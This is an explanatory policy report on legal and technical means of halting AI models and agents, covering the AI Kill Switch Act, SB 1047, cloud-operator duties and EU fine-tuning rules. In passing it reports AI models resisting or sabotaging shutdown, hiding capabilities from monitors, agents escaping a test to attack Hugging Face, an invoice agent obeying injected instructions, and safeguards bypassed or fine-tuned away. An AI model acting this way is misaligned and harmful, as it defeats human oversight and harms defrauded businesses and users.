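The laboratory is the company the sponsors had in mind, but the revenue test could still exclude its new models. The test refers to revenue from "such technology" in the previous year. If each model is a separate technology, a model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so its developer would not be covered for that model until 2027 at the earliest. On that reading, the law would not have covered Claude Fable 5 when the government ordered Anthropic to restrict it three days after its release. DHS could avoid this by treating all of a company's models as one technology, but the bill doesn't require it to.

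The bank fails the second test however large it is. It could run thousands of agents with access to its payment systems and have no duty under this bill to be able to stop them. If it offered an agent to customers in its app, it might pass the second test, but it would still need $500 million in revenue from the technology. Fees for ordinary accounts would presumably not count. C is in the same position as the bank, so it would have no duty to appoint someone to cancel the invoice agent's credential.

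A company that only publishes weights is probably not covered, because a download is not much like a hosted service and free files bring in little revenue. If the same company also sold access to the model through an API, it could be covered for the copy it ran. The instruction to consider how weights are made available suggests that the sponsors expect DHS to revisit this case.

### What a covered company must be able to do

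DHS would have to require covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing replies (which the bill calls stopping inference), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. The ability to make targeted suspensions clearly improves on SB 1047, because it prepares companies for trouble with one customer as well as for a disaster.

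The bill could also change how A and B work together, because it requires A to be able to suspend a user whom either A or DHS has identified as a risk. If B uses one key for all its customers, A might have to make B label each customer's requests. OpenAI currently recommends this but doesn't require it.

DHS would also have to consider a graduated system with milder measures, including slowing a model down, disabling one capability, and moving an operation to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Lieu's office describes the ability to throttle a system as a requirement in its press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). However, the bill only requires DHS to consider throttling, along with the risk that a halt could disrupt critical infrastructure.

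The bill's list of four abilities doesn't mention queues, credentials or sub-agents. A could have all four abilities for its model, and C's finished payments would still go out at 4:05. DHS might add such details to its rules, or to the voluntary standards it would have to publish within 180 days, but the bill does not specifically instruct it to.

### When the government could order a halt

DHS could issue an emergency order once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

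- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
- unintended conduct by the technology that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the technology of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

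The last category has no minimum damage. When C's agent follows instructions hidden in a fraudulent invoice, it arguably pursues a goal that neither A nor C intended. Under a literal reading, a single fraudulent payment could be a covered incident, which A would have to report to DHS within 15 days of learning of it. The bill's examples are more serious, such as an agent that alters its own safety restrictions or gains access to its weights. DHS would need to explain how to tell a covered incident from a routine malfunction, or it could receive many reports of minor payment fraud.

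The order must be proportionate to the incident and may direct the company to use any of the four required abilities. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, confirm to DHS that it has complied, and notify "each operator or user" of the order and its likely effects. It must do all this as soon as practicable, and DHS must verify that it did.

The duty to notify applies only "to the extent practicable". If A received an order to suspend B's account, A could warn B, but B would have to forward the warning to C only if B was also a covered company under the order. A federal shutdown could therefore surprise C as much as an ordinary suspension by A would.

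A company that disagreed with the order would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. If DHS didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking DHS to reconsider would not suspend the order, so an agent builder that depended on the model could lose most of a week's business before anyone reviewed the decision.

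The maximum civil penalty is $2 million for each day of a violation, such as failing to maintain the required abilities. It rises to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Both penalties require notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and DHS must consider whether the company acted in good faith. A company is not liable for minor violations and technical defects that it corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

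The bill's trigger is narrower than its sponsors' account suggests. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the restrictions on Fable 5 and to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the Fable 5 case, researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. That alone does not obviously match any of the bill's four kinds of incident, so the government might still have needed its export powers to act before anyone was harmed.

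It is also uncertain whether the bill covers the Hugging Face case, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. But the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they attacked. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, while the test involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill may therefore not cover a laboratory's internal use of new models, where no outside customer could notice or stop a problem.

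### Can an agent builder stop a model it does not hold?

B is the hardest case in the table if it becomes large enough. Suppose B hosts its own agents, all of which use A's model, and earns $700 million a year from them. B operates a system that incorporates the model, and its customers reach the model through B's service. It is less clear whether the $700 million comes "from" A's model, because customers are also paying for B's software and support. If DHS counts all of it, B is a covered entity.

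B would then need the four abilities. It can end its customers' access, suspend individual accounts and stop its agents from calling the model. But it cannot shut down a model on A's servers, and A would not give B a switch that cut off A's other customers.

The text can be read in at least two ways. It requires a company to be able to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity". This could mean that A must be able to stop the model because the model belongs to A, while B has no such duty for the model. Alternatively, B's agent could itself be a covered technology, since the definition of an AI system includes software that operates autonomously by using AI. B would then have to be able to shut down its agent, which it can do.

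The second reading gives B a sensible duty, but whether that duty applies depends on the compute test. B may have spent very little on computing to build the agent, in which case the agent passes the $100 million threshold only if DHS includes what A spent on training the model. The bill does not specify whether DHS should include that spending.

The revenue test could also produce odd results. If B divided the same business equally among models from three companies, it would earn about $233 million from each. None would reach $500 million, so B might fall outside the law. B also would not clearly "operate" anything if it sold software for C to run on D's servers, as in the original example. Two builders with the same product and revenue could have different duties because of where their software runs.

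DHS could settle most of this with one rule requiring A to be able to stop the model and B to be able to stop the agent, including queued work and any sub-agents. That would match what each company can do, but it would still leave out smaller builders, whose agents can hold the same credentials.

### The arguments over the federal bill

The sponsors mainly argue that nothing currently guarantees an off switch. Lieu's office notes that developers of powerful models have no duty to maintain one, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, makes the same point in the press release. California's experience supports them, since even the duty to disclose a missing switch did not survive there. A company can remove voluntary controls when they become expensive, even if they are good.

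Lieu also wants the government to have clear authority. He complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. An export order depends on who is foreign, which Anthropic could not check, whereas a DHS order could name an account or a pattern of use. The bill would also require a report to Congress and provide a way to appeal, but it would not expressly require DHS to give the company its reasons.

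Supporters also say that shutdown controls could help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects developers with reliable controls to win more customers. His prediction is plausible for a bank choosing an agent, but it also suggests that the best companies already have a commercial reason to build the controls. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but the press release does not give the question. People who want an off switch may not have considered who should operate it, or what happens to the businesses that depend on the model.

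Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues the opposing case in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The evidence so far supports him. Fable 5 kept answering for more than four hours after Anthropic received its order, and OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only a week after the attack ended. DHS would also have to make a formal determination and consult two other officials first.

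But this objection applies mostly to the order. The duty to maintain a switch could still help a company that noticed a problem itself and wanted to act within minutes. That duty would probably do more good than the emergency power, which has received more attention.

Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. That is a real risk if DHS writes a checklist that a company can pass by showing an inspector a shutdown button. The warning is less convincing as an argument against any minimum, especially for companies that would otherwise do nothing. A rule requiring regular tests of the switch would be harder to meet in name only.

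Thierer argues that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage against foreign competitors because American law does not govern Chinese systems. The Reason article compares AI with commercial drones, where it blames years of American approvals for China's lead. The comparison is loose, because the bill does not require approval before a model's release. The largest laboratories can already block accounts and withdraw models, so their additional costs may be modest. Thierer's point is stronger for enforcement, because DHS could fine a foreign company that sold API access in the United States but would have more trouble making the company stop a model abroad.

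The most serious objection is that the government could abuse this power. A government that disliked what a model wrote about it might be tempted to declare a loss of control so that it could shut the model down. Thierer calls a government power to switch off an information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" and raises First Amendment concerns about free speech. *Reason* recalls a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of similar fears.

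The bill's safeguards only partly answer this. DHS must find that an incident has occurred, its response must be proportionate, and a court can review it. But the bill defines loss of control broadly, and the order takes effect before any review. The bill also requires A to be able to suspend accounts that DHS identifies as likely to break the law or merely the company's terms of service. It doesn't make clear whether DHS could require a suspension when no covered incident had occurred. A narrower definition and a faster independent review would reduce the danger without removing the duty to keep a switch.

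### The federal bill and state law in late 2026

On 26 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If it does not pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may be better in the new Congress, because Democrats will control the House and, on 18 November, they elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post there.

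Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), could limit what states do in the meantime. The bill, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, deals with federal oversight of the most advanced models. The version they introduced would prevent states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers in three areas: transparency about risks, audits by outsiders and the reporting of incidents.

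A state might still be able to require a developer to keep an off switch, as SB 1047 would have done, because shutdown is not one of the three. But it could have trouble requiring the developer to publish the conditions for using the switch, have an auditor check them, or report an incident that led to a shutdown. A new version of the disclosure that California dropped from SB 53 would be particularly vulnerable, because it is a transparency rule. The AI Kill Switch Act has no general ban on state shutdown laws, so on its own it would leave California free to add duties for agent builders and deployers.

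The FRONTIER Act's effect on states may change. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. She had not released the text by 26 November. Lieu takes a similar position. He accepts that a reasonable federal standard could replace some state rules, but told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. He is also drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

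## Cloud operators as a third place to halt an agent

SB 1047 was mainly about developers, but it also gave a shutdown duty to companies that own large groups of computers. D is such a company in the invoice example. It rents C a server and can switch that server off, even though it knows nothing about C's suppliers.

If the harness and the queue both run on D's server, switching it off at 4:00 on the Friday afternoon would have worked better than A's block. A stopped its own model, but the harness switched to another company's model and the queue sent 25 payments. Switching off the server would have stopped the harness and the queue together, and only the six payments already at the bank would have cleared. It would also have stopped any other software on that server and left C with half-finished supplier records to sort out.

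A deployer can normally switch off its rented server itself, so the cloud operator's power to do so matters most when the deployer cannot or will not act. Suppose a fraudster downloads an open-weight model, rents servers from a cloud operator and runs an agent that sends fake invoices to hundreds of manufacturers. The model's developer cannot refuse his requests because he runs the model himself, and he is also the deployer. Banks can block individual payments, but only the cloud operator can stop the agent. If the fraudster used his own hardware, the cloud operator could not stop it either.

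### The proposal to use cloud companies as enforcers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could help enforce AI rules much as banks help enforce the rules against money laundering. The cloud companies would protect models from theft, keep records of their customers, check what large customers were doing, and restrict those that broke the rules. The restriction could be mild, such as turning off one task or giving it less computing power, which resembles the throttling that the AI Kill Switch Act would have DHS consider.

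Advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few companies own one. A regulator could therefore reach many AI companies through a handful of cloud operators, which already hold billing records and can cut customers off. Heim and colleagues think this system still lacks formal rules on who may use computing power at a given scale, channels between cloud operators and regulators, and a clear division of authority. They also want a way for customers to appeal.

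*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and several co-authors, would also let the authorities call on a cloud operator, the developer or both to shut a model down in an emergency. The underlying worry appears in ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, which warns that companies are racing to build AI smarter than humans, in the form of agents that make their own plans and act in the real world. If such an agent had disabled its developer's controls, a second company with a separate switch would be valuable.

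A cloud operator might hesitate to halt a large customer, because it would lose revenue and might face a claim for damages if the alarm was false. A regulator could have the power to halt agents instead and compensate companies for needless shutdowns, but it would know even less than D about what it was stopping. It would also have to find the machines before it could inspect them or shut them down, which is why *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists tracking the location of AI chips among the tools for a halt.

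### What section 22604 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) put the cloud operators' duties in section 22604. They applied to anyone who operated a "computing cluster", meaning a set of machines that:

- data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected, directly or through other machines in the set;
- had a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second;
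- could train AI.

A cluster of the minimum size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the bill's training threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The definition therefore covered owners of very large AI data centres but not a small company that rents ordinary web servers.

The operator of such a cluster had these duties only when a customer used computing resources "sufficient to train a covered model". The operator then needed written policies for collecting the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and for assessing whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It had to repeat the checks each time the customer returned for that much computing power. It also had to keep the IP addresses from which the customer managed its account, and hold records of its checks for seven years in case the Attorney General asked for them.

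The same policies had to include the ability to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control", which covers running a model as well as training it. If A trained its model on a rented cluster and also served its customers from there, the operator would have needed to be able to stop both the training and the service. Stopping the service would cut off B, C and everyone else who used the model.

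C would not have triggered any of this. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days. At that rate, a customer with eight H100s would need more than 1,800 years. C's server probably has no AI chips, because it only runs the harness and sends text to A. Even if D owned one of the largest clusters in the world, section 22604 would not have required D to be able to stop C's agent.

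The fraudster would probably have escaped too, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The section therefore missed most cases in which D is the only company able to stop an agent. It was much better suited to halting a laboratory's training run, or a very large deployment by a customer that had ignored its own safety protocol.

An earlier draft of the bill focused more on models in use. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, operators had to assess each year whether a customer intended to deploy a covered model. They also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". The final bill changed the assessment to cover training instead of deployment and dropped the reference to an emergency. It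 required operators to be able to shut a model down but set no conditions for doing so. Developers had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but section 22604 did not require this of operators.

The fines were small for companies of this size. An operator would have faced up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. A customer training a covered model would have used more than $100 million of computing power, and a $50,000 fine is less than 0.05% of that. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and an injunction, which would probably have worried an operator more.

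### What the operator can see

A cloud operator knows how many machines a customer has rented and for how long. It can usually also measure their power consumption and the traffic between them. Heim and colleagues conclude that this information is probably enough to recognise a large training run, or a model serving many users, without reading the customer's data. Training keeps thousands of chips busy and constantly exchanging data, which is hard to hide without wasting a lot of money.

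An agent's harness leaves no such pattern. C's server sends some text, waits for a reply, looks up a purchase order and contacts the bank, much like ordinary accounting software. A fraudulent payment uses the same amount of computing as a genuine one. D could learn more by reading C's files, but Heim and colleagues reject that kind of access, and C would have good reason to switch to another provider.

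Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as "highly feasible" because cloud companies already do it. In 2024, an operator could not halt a particular model wherever customers ran it without looking at their code or data. "Confidential computing" may eventually help by using protected areas of a chip to let a customer prove one fact about its work, such as which test it ran on a model, while keeping the rest secret. Heim and colleagues note that nobody had yet fully validated these methods in commercial use. A proof that C uses an approved model also would not show that the agent is paying the right supplier.

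D would therefore usually depend on a complaint. If manufacturers traced the fake invoices to one of D's servers, D could match the server to an account and suspend it. So for this sort of agent, a reliable contact point for victims and police is more useful than constant monitoring by D.

### Servers that belong to someone else's product

A cloud operator can halt an agent only on the machines it controls. Like the deployer's own stop, this leaves the developer's model running for everyone else, which is the right result unless the fault is in the model.

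The operator that hosts A's model can stop it by switching off A's servers, but this affects every customer those servers support. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 a "de facto global shutdown". A company that only supplied the servers would be even less able than Anthropic to keep the model running for some users, because it does not hold the customer accounts.

An agent may also use several clouds. C might keep the harness with D, the payment queue with a second company and a backup copy with a third, while A's model runs on a fourth company's machines. Axios writes that powerful AI systems run across so many computers that there is "no single plug to pull". If D switched off the harness, the backup could start within minutes, because C designed it to take over during power cuts.

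Heim and colleagues discuss how a developer could deliberately split a training run among several cloud companies so that none sees the whole. They compare this to breaking up a bank deposit to avoid a reporting limit. Spreading a run widely enough to escape notice would be slow and expensive, and might require more than ten providers. This is reassuring about training but much less so about agents, because a harness is small enough to copy to a new cloud account in a few minutes. A fraudster whom D had cut off could soon be back with another operator unless the companies shared information, and sharing it raises concerns about customers' privacy and competition law.

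A cloud operator's power to halt an agent also loses much of its value if the operator and the developer are the same company or close partners. A laboratory that owns its data centre is unlikely to cut itself off over a problem it has already decided to ignore. Section 22604 applied to operators only when they had a customer, so a laboratory using its own cluster would have had only its duties as a developer. Heim and colleagues want internal use covered as well, with whistleblower schemes or direct inspections to make up for the lack of an outside operator. Conversely, a cloud company that sells its own models might be a little too willing to suspend a rival's.

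### Rules on knowing the customer

The federal government has paid more attention to who rents computers than to what those customers' agents do. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies run "customer identification programs" like those of banks. Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024) lists the information the companies would collect, including customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. A cloud company would also be responsible for its foreign resellers and, where appropriate, stop doing business with those that broke the rules.

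Parts of the proposal could lead to an agent being halted. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* explains that a company's program would have to include a response, such as extra monitoring or closing the account, for when it could not verify a foreign customer's identity. The department could also prohibit or restrict access by certain foreign persons, or by people in certain countries, according to the National Law Review. Heim and colleagues note that this power was limited to foreign customers with a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. It would not cover an American fraudster, or a properly identified foreign company whose agent had simply malfunctioned.

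Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that federal law forbids cloud companies to disclose some of that information without a subpoena or other legal process. It added that American customers would have to prove they were American. C would therefore have had to show identity documents to rent a server, although the rule did not address C's agent.

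The proposal does not seem to have become law. A tracker's copy of the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) showed no matching final rule in February 2026. In May, *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by the identity-checking company VOVE ID, described the final rule as still to come. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, the one on AI, in January 2025. But a Federal Register (2026) notice that continued the underlying national emergency in March 2026 still named the other order, from 2021. The department could therefore still finalize at least the identity-check requirements.

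It has since acted through export controls, publishing an interim rule on 19 November 2026 on companies that use American chips remotely through data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. The new rule requires a licence when a data centre gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading customers across its buildings.

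Operators already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Refusal of a licence could stop every agent that the affected customers run there, including agents that are behaving properly. Under the rule, unlike the order against Fable 5, data centres are at least expected to find out in advance which customers are covered.

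Its legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such services. If a court held that renting out computing capacity is not an export, the government would lose this way of making a cloud operator cut off a customer.

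### When the cloud company sells the model

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other companies' models through their own platforms. Heim and colleagues exclude this service from their definition of a compute provider, though they say the same powers could help if governments wanted to regulate it. A reseller also manages the customer's account, so it can refuse that customer's requests much as A would.

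Suppose B buys A's model through a cloud platform. If the platform forwards requests to A's servers, A can stop answering them without the platform's help. If the platform runs its own copy of the weights, A has to rely on its contract, or on technical access that the contract gives it.

| How the agent gets its model | Who can refuse one customer | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from A | A | A |
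| From a platform that forwards requests to A | The platform; also A, if it can tell customers apart | Either |
| From a platform that runs the weights itself | The platform, perhaps at A's request | The platform; A through its contract or agreed access |
| Open weights on rented machines | The cloud operator, by stopping the machines | Nobody, once people have downloaded copies |

A model resold through a cloud platform therefore needs its own shutdown plan. Fable 5 returned to the cloud services later than to Anthropic's own platforms. A delay in restoring a model matters little, but the same delay in an emergency shutdown would leave some customers' agents running after A believed it had stopped them. A and the platform would need to agree who handles urgent requests outside working hours, and whether the platform must act on A's request without further evidence.

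The AI Kill Switch Act might require part of this. A platform that runs a covered model and earns enough from it appears to meet the bill's three tests. It would then need the same four abilities as a laboratory, even if another company trained the model.

If C rents its server and buys the model from the same cloud company, that company can stop the harness and withhold the model's replies by closing one account. But C's website, payroll and records may be in the same account, so C should ask for a way to suspend the agent separately. C would still have to call the bank about the credential, which remains valid after the server is shut down.

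## Fine-tuned models and downloaded weights

In the examples so far, nobody changed company A's model after A trained it. But many companies adapt a model before building an agent on it, and some run the adapted version on their own machines. Suppose B fine-tunes A's model on several thousand correctly processed invoices. If the new version starts paying the wrong suppliers, it is no longer obvious which of the two companies should be able to stop it.

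The EU and California both approached this question by measuring how much computing power the company that fine-tuned the model used. But a company can stop a model only on machines it controls, however much computing power it used for training.

### Where the adapted model runs

If A hosts the fine-tuned model, A can refuse requests for it as it can for any other model. If B has ordered a separate version for each customer, A may also be able to block C's version and leave the rest running, even if B uses one key for all of them. B can stop sending requests, but it cannot move its version to another company's servers because A never hands over the weights.

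Control of the weights may also affect who counts as having modified the model, according to a footnote in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which gives fine-tuning through an API as the example. If A counts as the modifier, the fine-tune remains part of A's original model. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. A would then stay responsible for the model however much training B paid for, which makes sense because A can still shut it down.

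A customer with strict security rules might instead pay A for a copy of the weights to run in its own data centre. Under the guidelines, copying a model onto a customer's machines counts as placing it on the EU market, so A is still the model's provider. But A can no longer refuse requests, because they never reach its servers. It has to rely on the contract, which could require the customer to stop the model when A asks. A could also supply software that loads the weights only with a valid licence key, but a customer with the raw files might load them with other software.

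SB 1047's treatment of such copies changed as the bill moved through the legislature. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who supported the bill, reproduces the June 2024 wording in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. That draft's exemption for standard licences, described earlier, would not have covered a copy that A had licensed to one customer after negotiation, so the copy would have needed an off switch if it ran on a large computing cluster. Under the final bill, the requirement would have depended on whether A's contractual right to demand a halt counted as control.

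With an open-weight model, the original developer usually has no negotiated contract either. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August 2026, is an open-weight model for agents that run locally. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that it has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. If C ran its invoice agent on Muse Glimmer, Meta could not block any of the agent's requests. Meta would probably not know that the agent existed, since downloaded weights send it no usage data or record of how agents behave, as Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* points out. C could stop the model as well as the rest of the agent.

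### The EU and California compute tests

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model counts as the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model.

The modifier may not know how much computing power the original took, and may have no way to estimate it. In that case, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure:

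- for a model with systemic risk, a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24;
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 also set a relative threshold for fine-tuning, at 25% of the compute used to train the original model, but the bill that passed used fixed figures. A company would have counted as a developer if it fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Before starting the fine-tuning, it would have needed its own safety protocol and the ability to fully shut down the models it controlled.

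Suppose A trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $120 million. B then fine-tunes it on rented machines with 5 × 10^25 operations, one sixth of what A used, at a cost of $15 million.

| Test | Threshold for this model | Does B take on the duties for the modified model? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, draft of June 2024 | 25% of the original, or 7.5 × 10^25 | No |
| SB 1047 as passed | 3 × 10^25 and more than $10 million | Yes |
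| EU guidelines, original figure known | One third of the original, or 10^26 | No |
| EU guidelines, original figure unknown | About 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |

B would have been a developer in California but would not be a model provider in the EU, unless it could neither find out nor estimate A's figure. In that case a fallback threshold would apply, and for a model this large, B would exceed it 15 times over. A could therefore make B a model provider by keeping the figure secret. The June draft of SB 1047 avoided this by requiring the original developer to give fine-tuners enough information to work out whether they had crossed the threshold.

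If B did become a model provider under the EU guidelines, it would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission reasons that A could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. B would also receive a request to restrict or withdraw the modified version, if one were made. B's documentation duties would cover only its own changes.

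Even if B is not a model provider, it can be the provider of an AI system if it builds the fine-tuned model into an agent and sells the agent in the EU. The same would be true with an unmodified model. For a recruitment agent, B's duties would then include designing the stop function. C could take over as provider of the system through the changes of name, purpose or design described earlier, however little computing power it used.

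### Were cheap fine-tunes derivatives under SB 1047?

Almost every fine-tune costs far less than $10 million, and under SB 1047 a company that made such a fine-tune was not a developer. The original developer had to be able to shut down the "derivatives" it controlled, and section 22602(f)(3) defined which fine-tuned copies were derivatives. In the version that the California Legislature passed, a copy qualified if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

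Read literally, this leaves out ordinary fine-tunes. If B had spent $5,000 adapting A's model to invoices, the result would have cost too little to count as a derivative under (f)(3). A few larger fine-tunes would also have been left out. A fine-tune with 3.2 × 10^25 operations would use too much computing power to count under (f)(3), but at the prices in the example above it would cost $9.6 million, which is too little to make B a developer.

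The bill's supporters understood it differently. Mowshowitz writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer stays responsible for fine-tunes below the threshold. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

The $10 million condition was probably a drafting mistake. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, described the July version as covering copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, and mentioned no minimum cost. Senator Wiener amended the bill in August. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a supporter of the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amendments added a permanent $10 million threshold so that people who did small amounts of fine-tuning would never have obligations. His overview mentions no plan to relieve the original developer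 as well, but putting the same condition into the definition of a derivative appears to relieve them too.

A cheap fine-tune inside an agent would probably still have counted, for two reasons. Under (f)(4), a model combined with other software, such as an agent's harness, could also be a derivative. A fine-tuned copy also contains all the training that made the original a covered model, so a judge might have treated the copy as a covered model itself. A fine-tuned model on its own is a harder case.

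This would have mattered only for copies that A still controlled. Under either reading of (f)(3), if B ran its $5,000 fine-tune on rented servers, A would have had no duty to stop it because A didn't control it, and B would have had none because it spent too little.

### Is computing power a good measure of control?

A compute threshold is practical. A company can calculate how much compute it will use before it starts fine-tuning, and one that can spend $10 million on fine-tuning can afford a shutdown procedure. The Commission also wants a test that small companies can apply easily, but it concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

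A small fine-tune can use far less compute than the regulatory thresholds. Hugging Face found that one 80 GB chip was enough to fine-tune Muse Glimmer with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. At the rate Heim and colleagues estimated for large training runs, one such chip would perform about 1.3 × 10^20 operations in a week. SB 1047's threshold is more than 200,000 times higher, and the lower of the two EU fallback figures is about 250 times higher.

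A fine-tune far below these thresholds can still change how an agent behaves. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse help with scams and cyberattacks but probably cannot stop people who download them from removing the refusals by fine-tuning, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains. The change can also be accidental. If B's training examples include only invoices that C paid, the new version may become less likely to question a doubtful invoice.

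The EU guidelines leave some room for such cases. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's summary, describes the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. The main test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that a small fine-tune had made such a change, but B would be unlikely to reach that conclusion about its own product when the fine-tune falls below the one-third figure. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold for now.

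Several fine-tunes in a row can cause a similar problem. Calvin explains that SB 1047 counted only the computing power a company used itself, because others might already have fine-tuned an open model. That is fair to the last company, but ten companies could each use 10^25 operations, together change the model substantially, and all stay below the threshold. Calvin expected the courts to deal with companies that split up the work deliberately. The courts would have had less reason to act against ten companies working independently.

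Whose machines hold the weights is a better test of who can shut down a fine-tuned model than how much the model has changed, even if that change could be measured perfectly. Suppose company B pays for 5 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning on company A's servers, and A keeps the weights. SB 1047 would have made B a developer, but B would need A's help to shut the model down. Now suppose B downloads an open-weight model from A and spends $500 adapting it. No compute test would make B responsible for the model, yet only B can stop the copy on its own machines. Compute is better suited to deciding who should examine a new model for dangerous capabilities, because a company that has done a lot of training may have created some.

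### The dispute over open weights

The strongest public reaction to SB 1047's shutdown duty concerned models that anyone can download. Fei-Fei Li, codirector of Stanford University's Human-Centered AI Institute, wrote in Fortune (2024) that the bill would "shackle open-source development". She feared that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its developer might later have to delete it. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, objected in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that a company that releases its code cannot follow every change others make to it or ensure that an off switch still works.

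The bill didn't require developers to shut down models outside their control, which Lemley was right to say is technically impossible. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus replied to Li that the duty did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. Wiener also pointed to amendments that limited key requirements to models the developer controlled, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024).

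Li's worry applies better to hosted models, because the companies that depend on them can suddenly lose access. In June 2026, customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 within hours. A business with a downloaded copy would have kept working, which is a good reason for some companies to prefer open weights.

Other parts of the bill threatened open release more seriously. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or its derivatives would cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties. The rule applied even to copies outside the developer's control. Understanding AI argued of an earlier draft that developers might be able to comply only by not releasing open-weight models, since others could remove the safeguards. Calvin notes that the softer final version would have held a developer responsible only if its model had materially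 helped to cause the harm, so a model that gave a criminal no real advantage would not have counted. Newsom vetoed the bill, so it is unknown how many open models it would have stopped.

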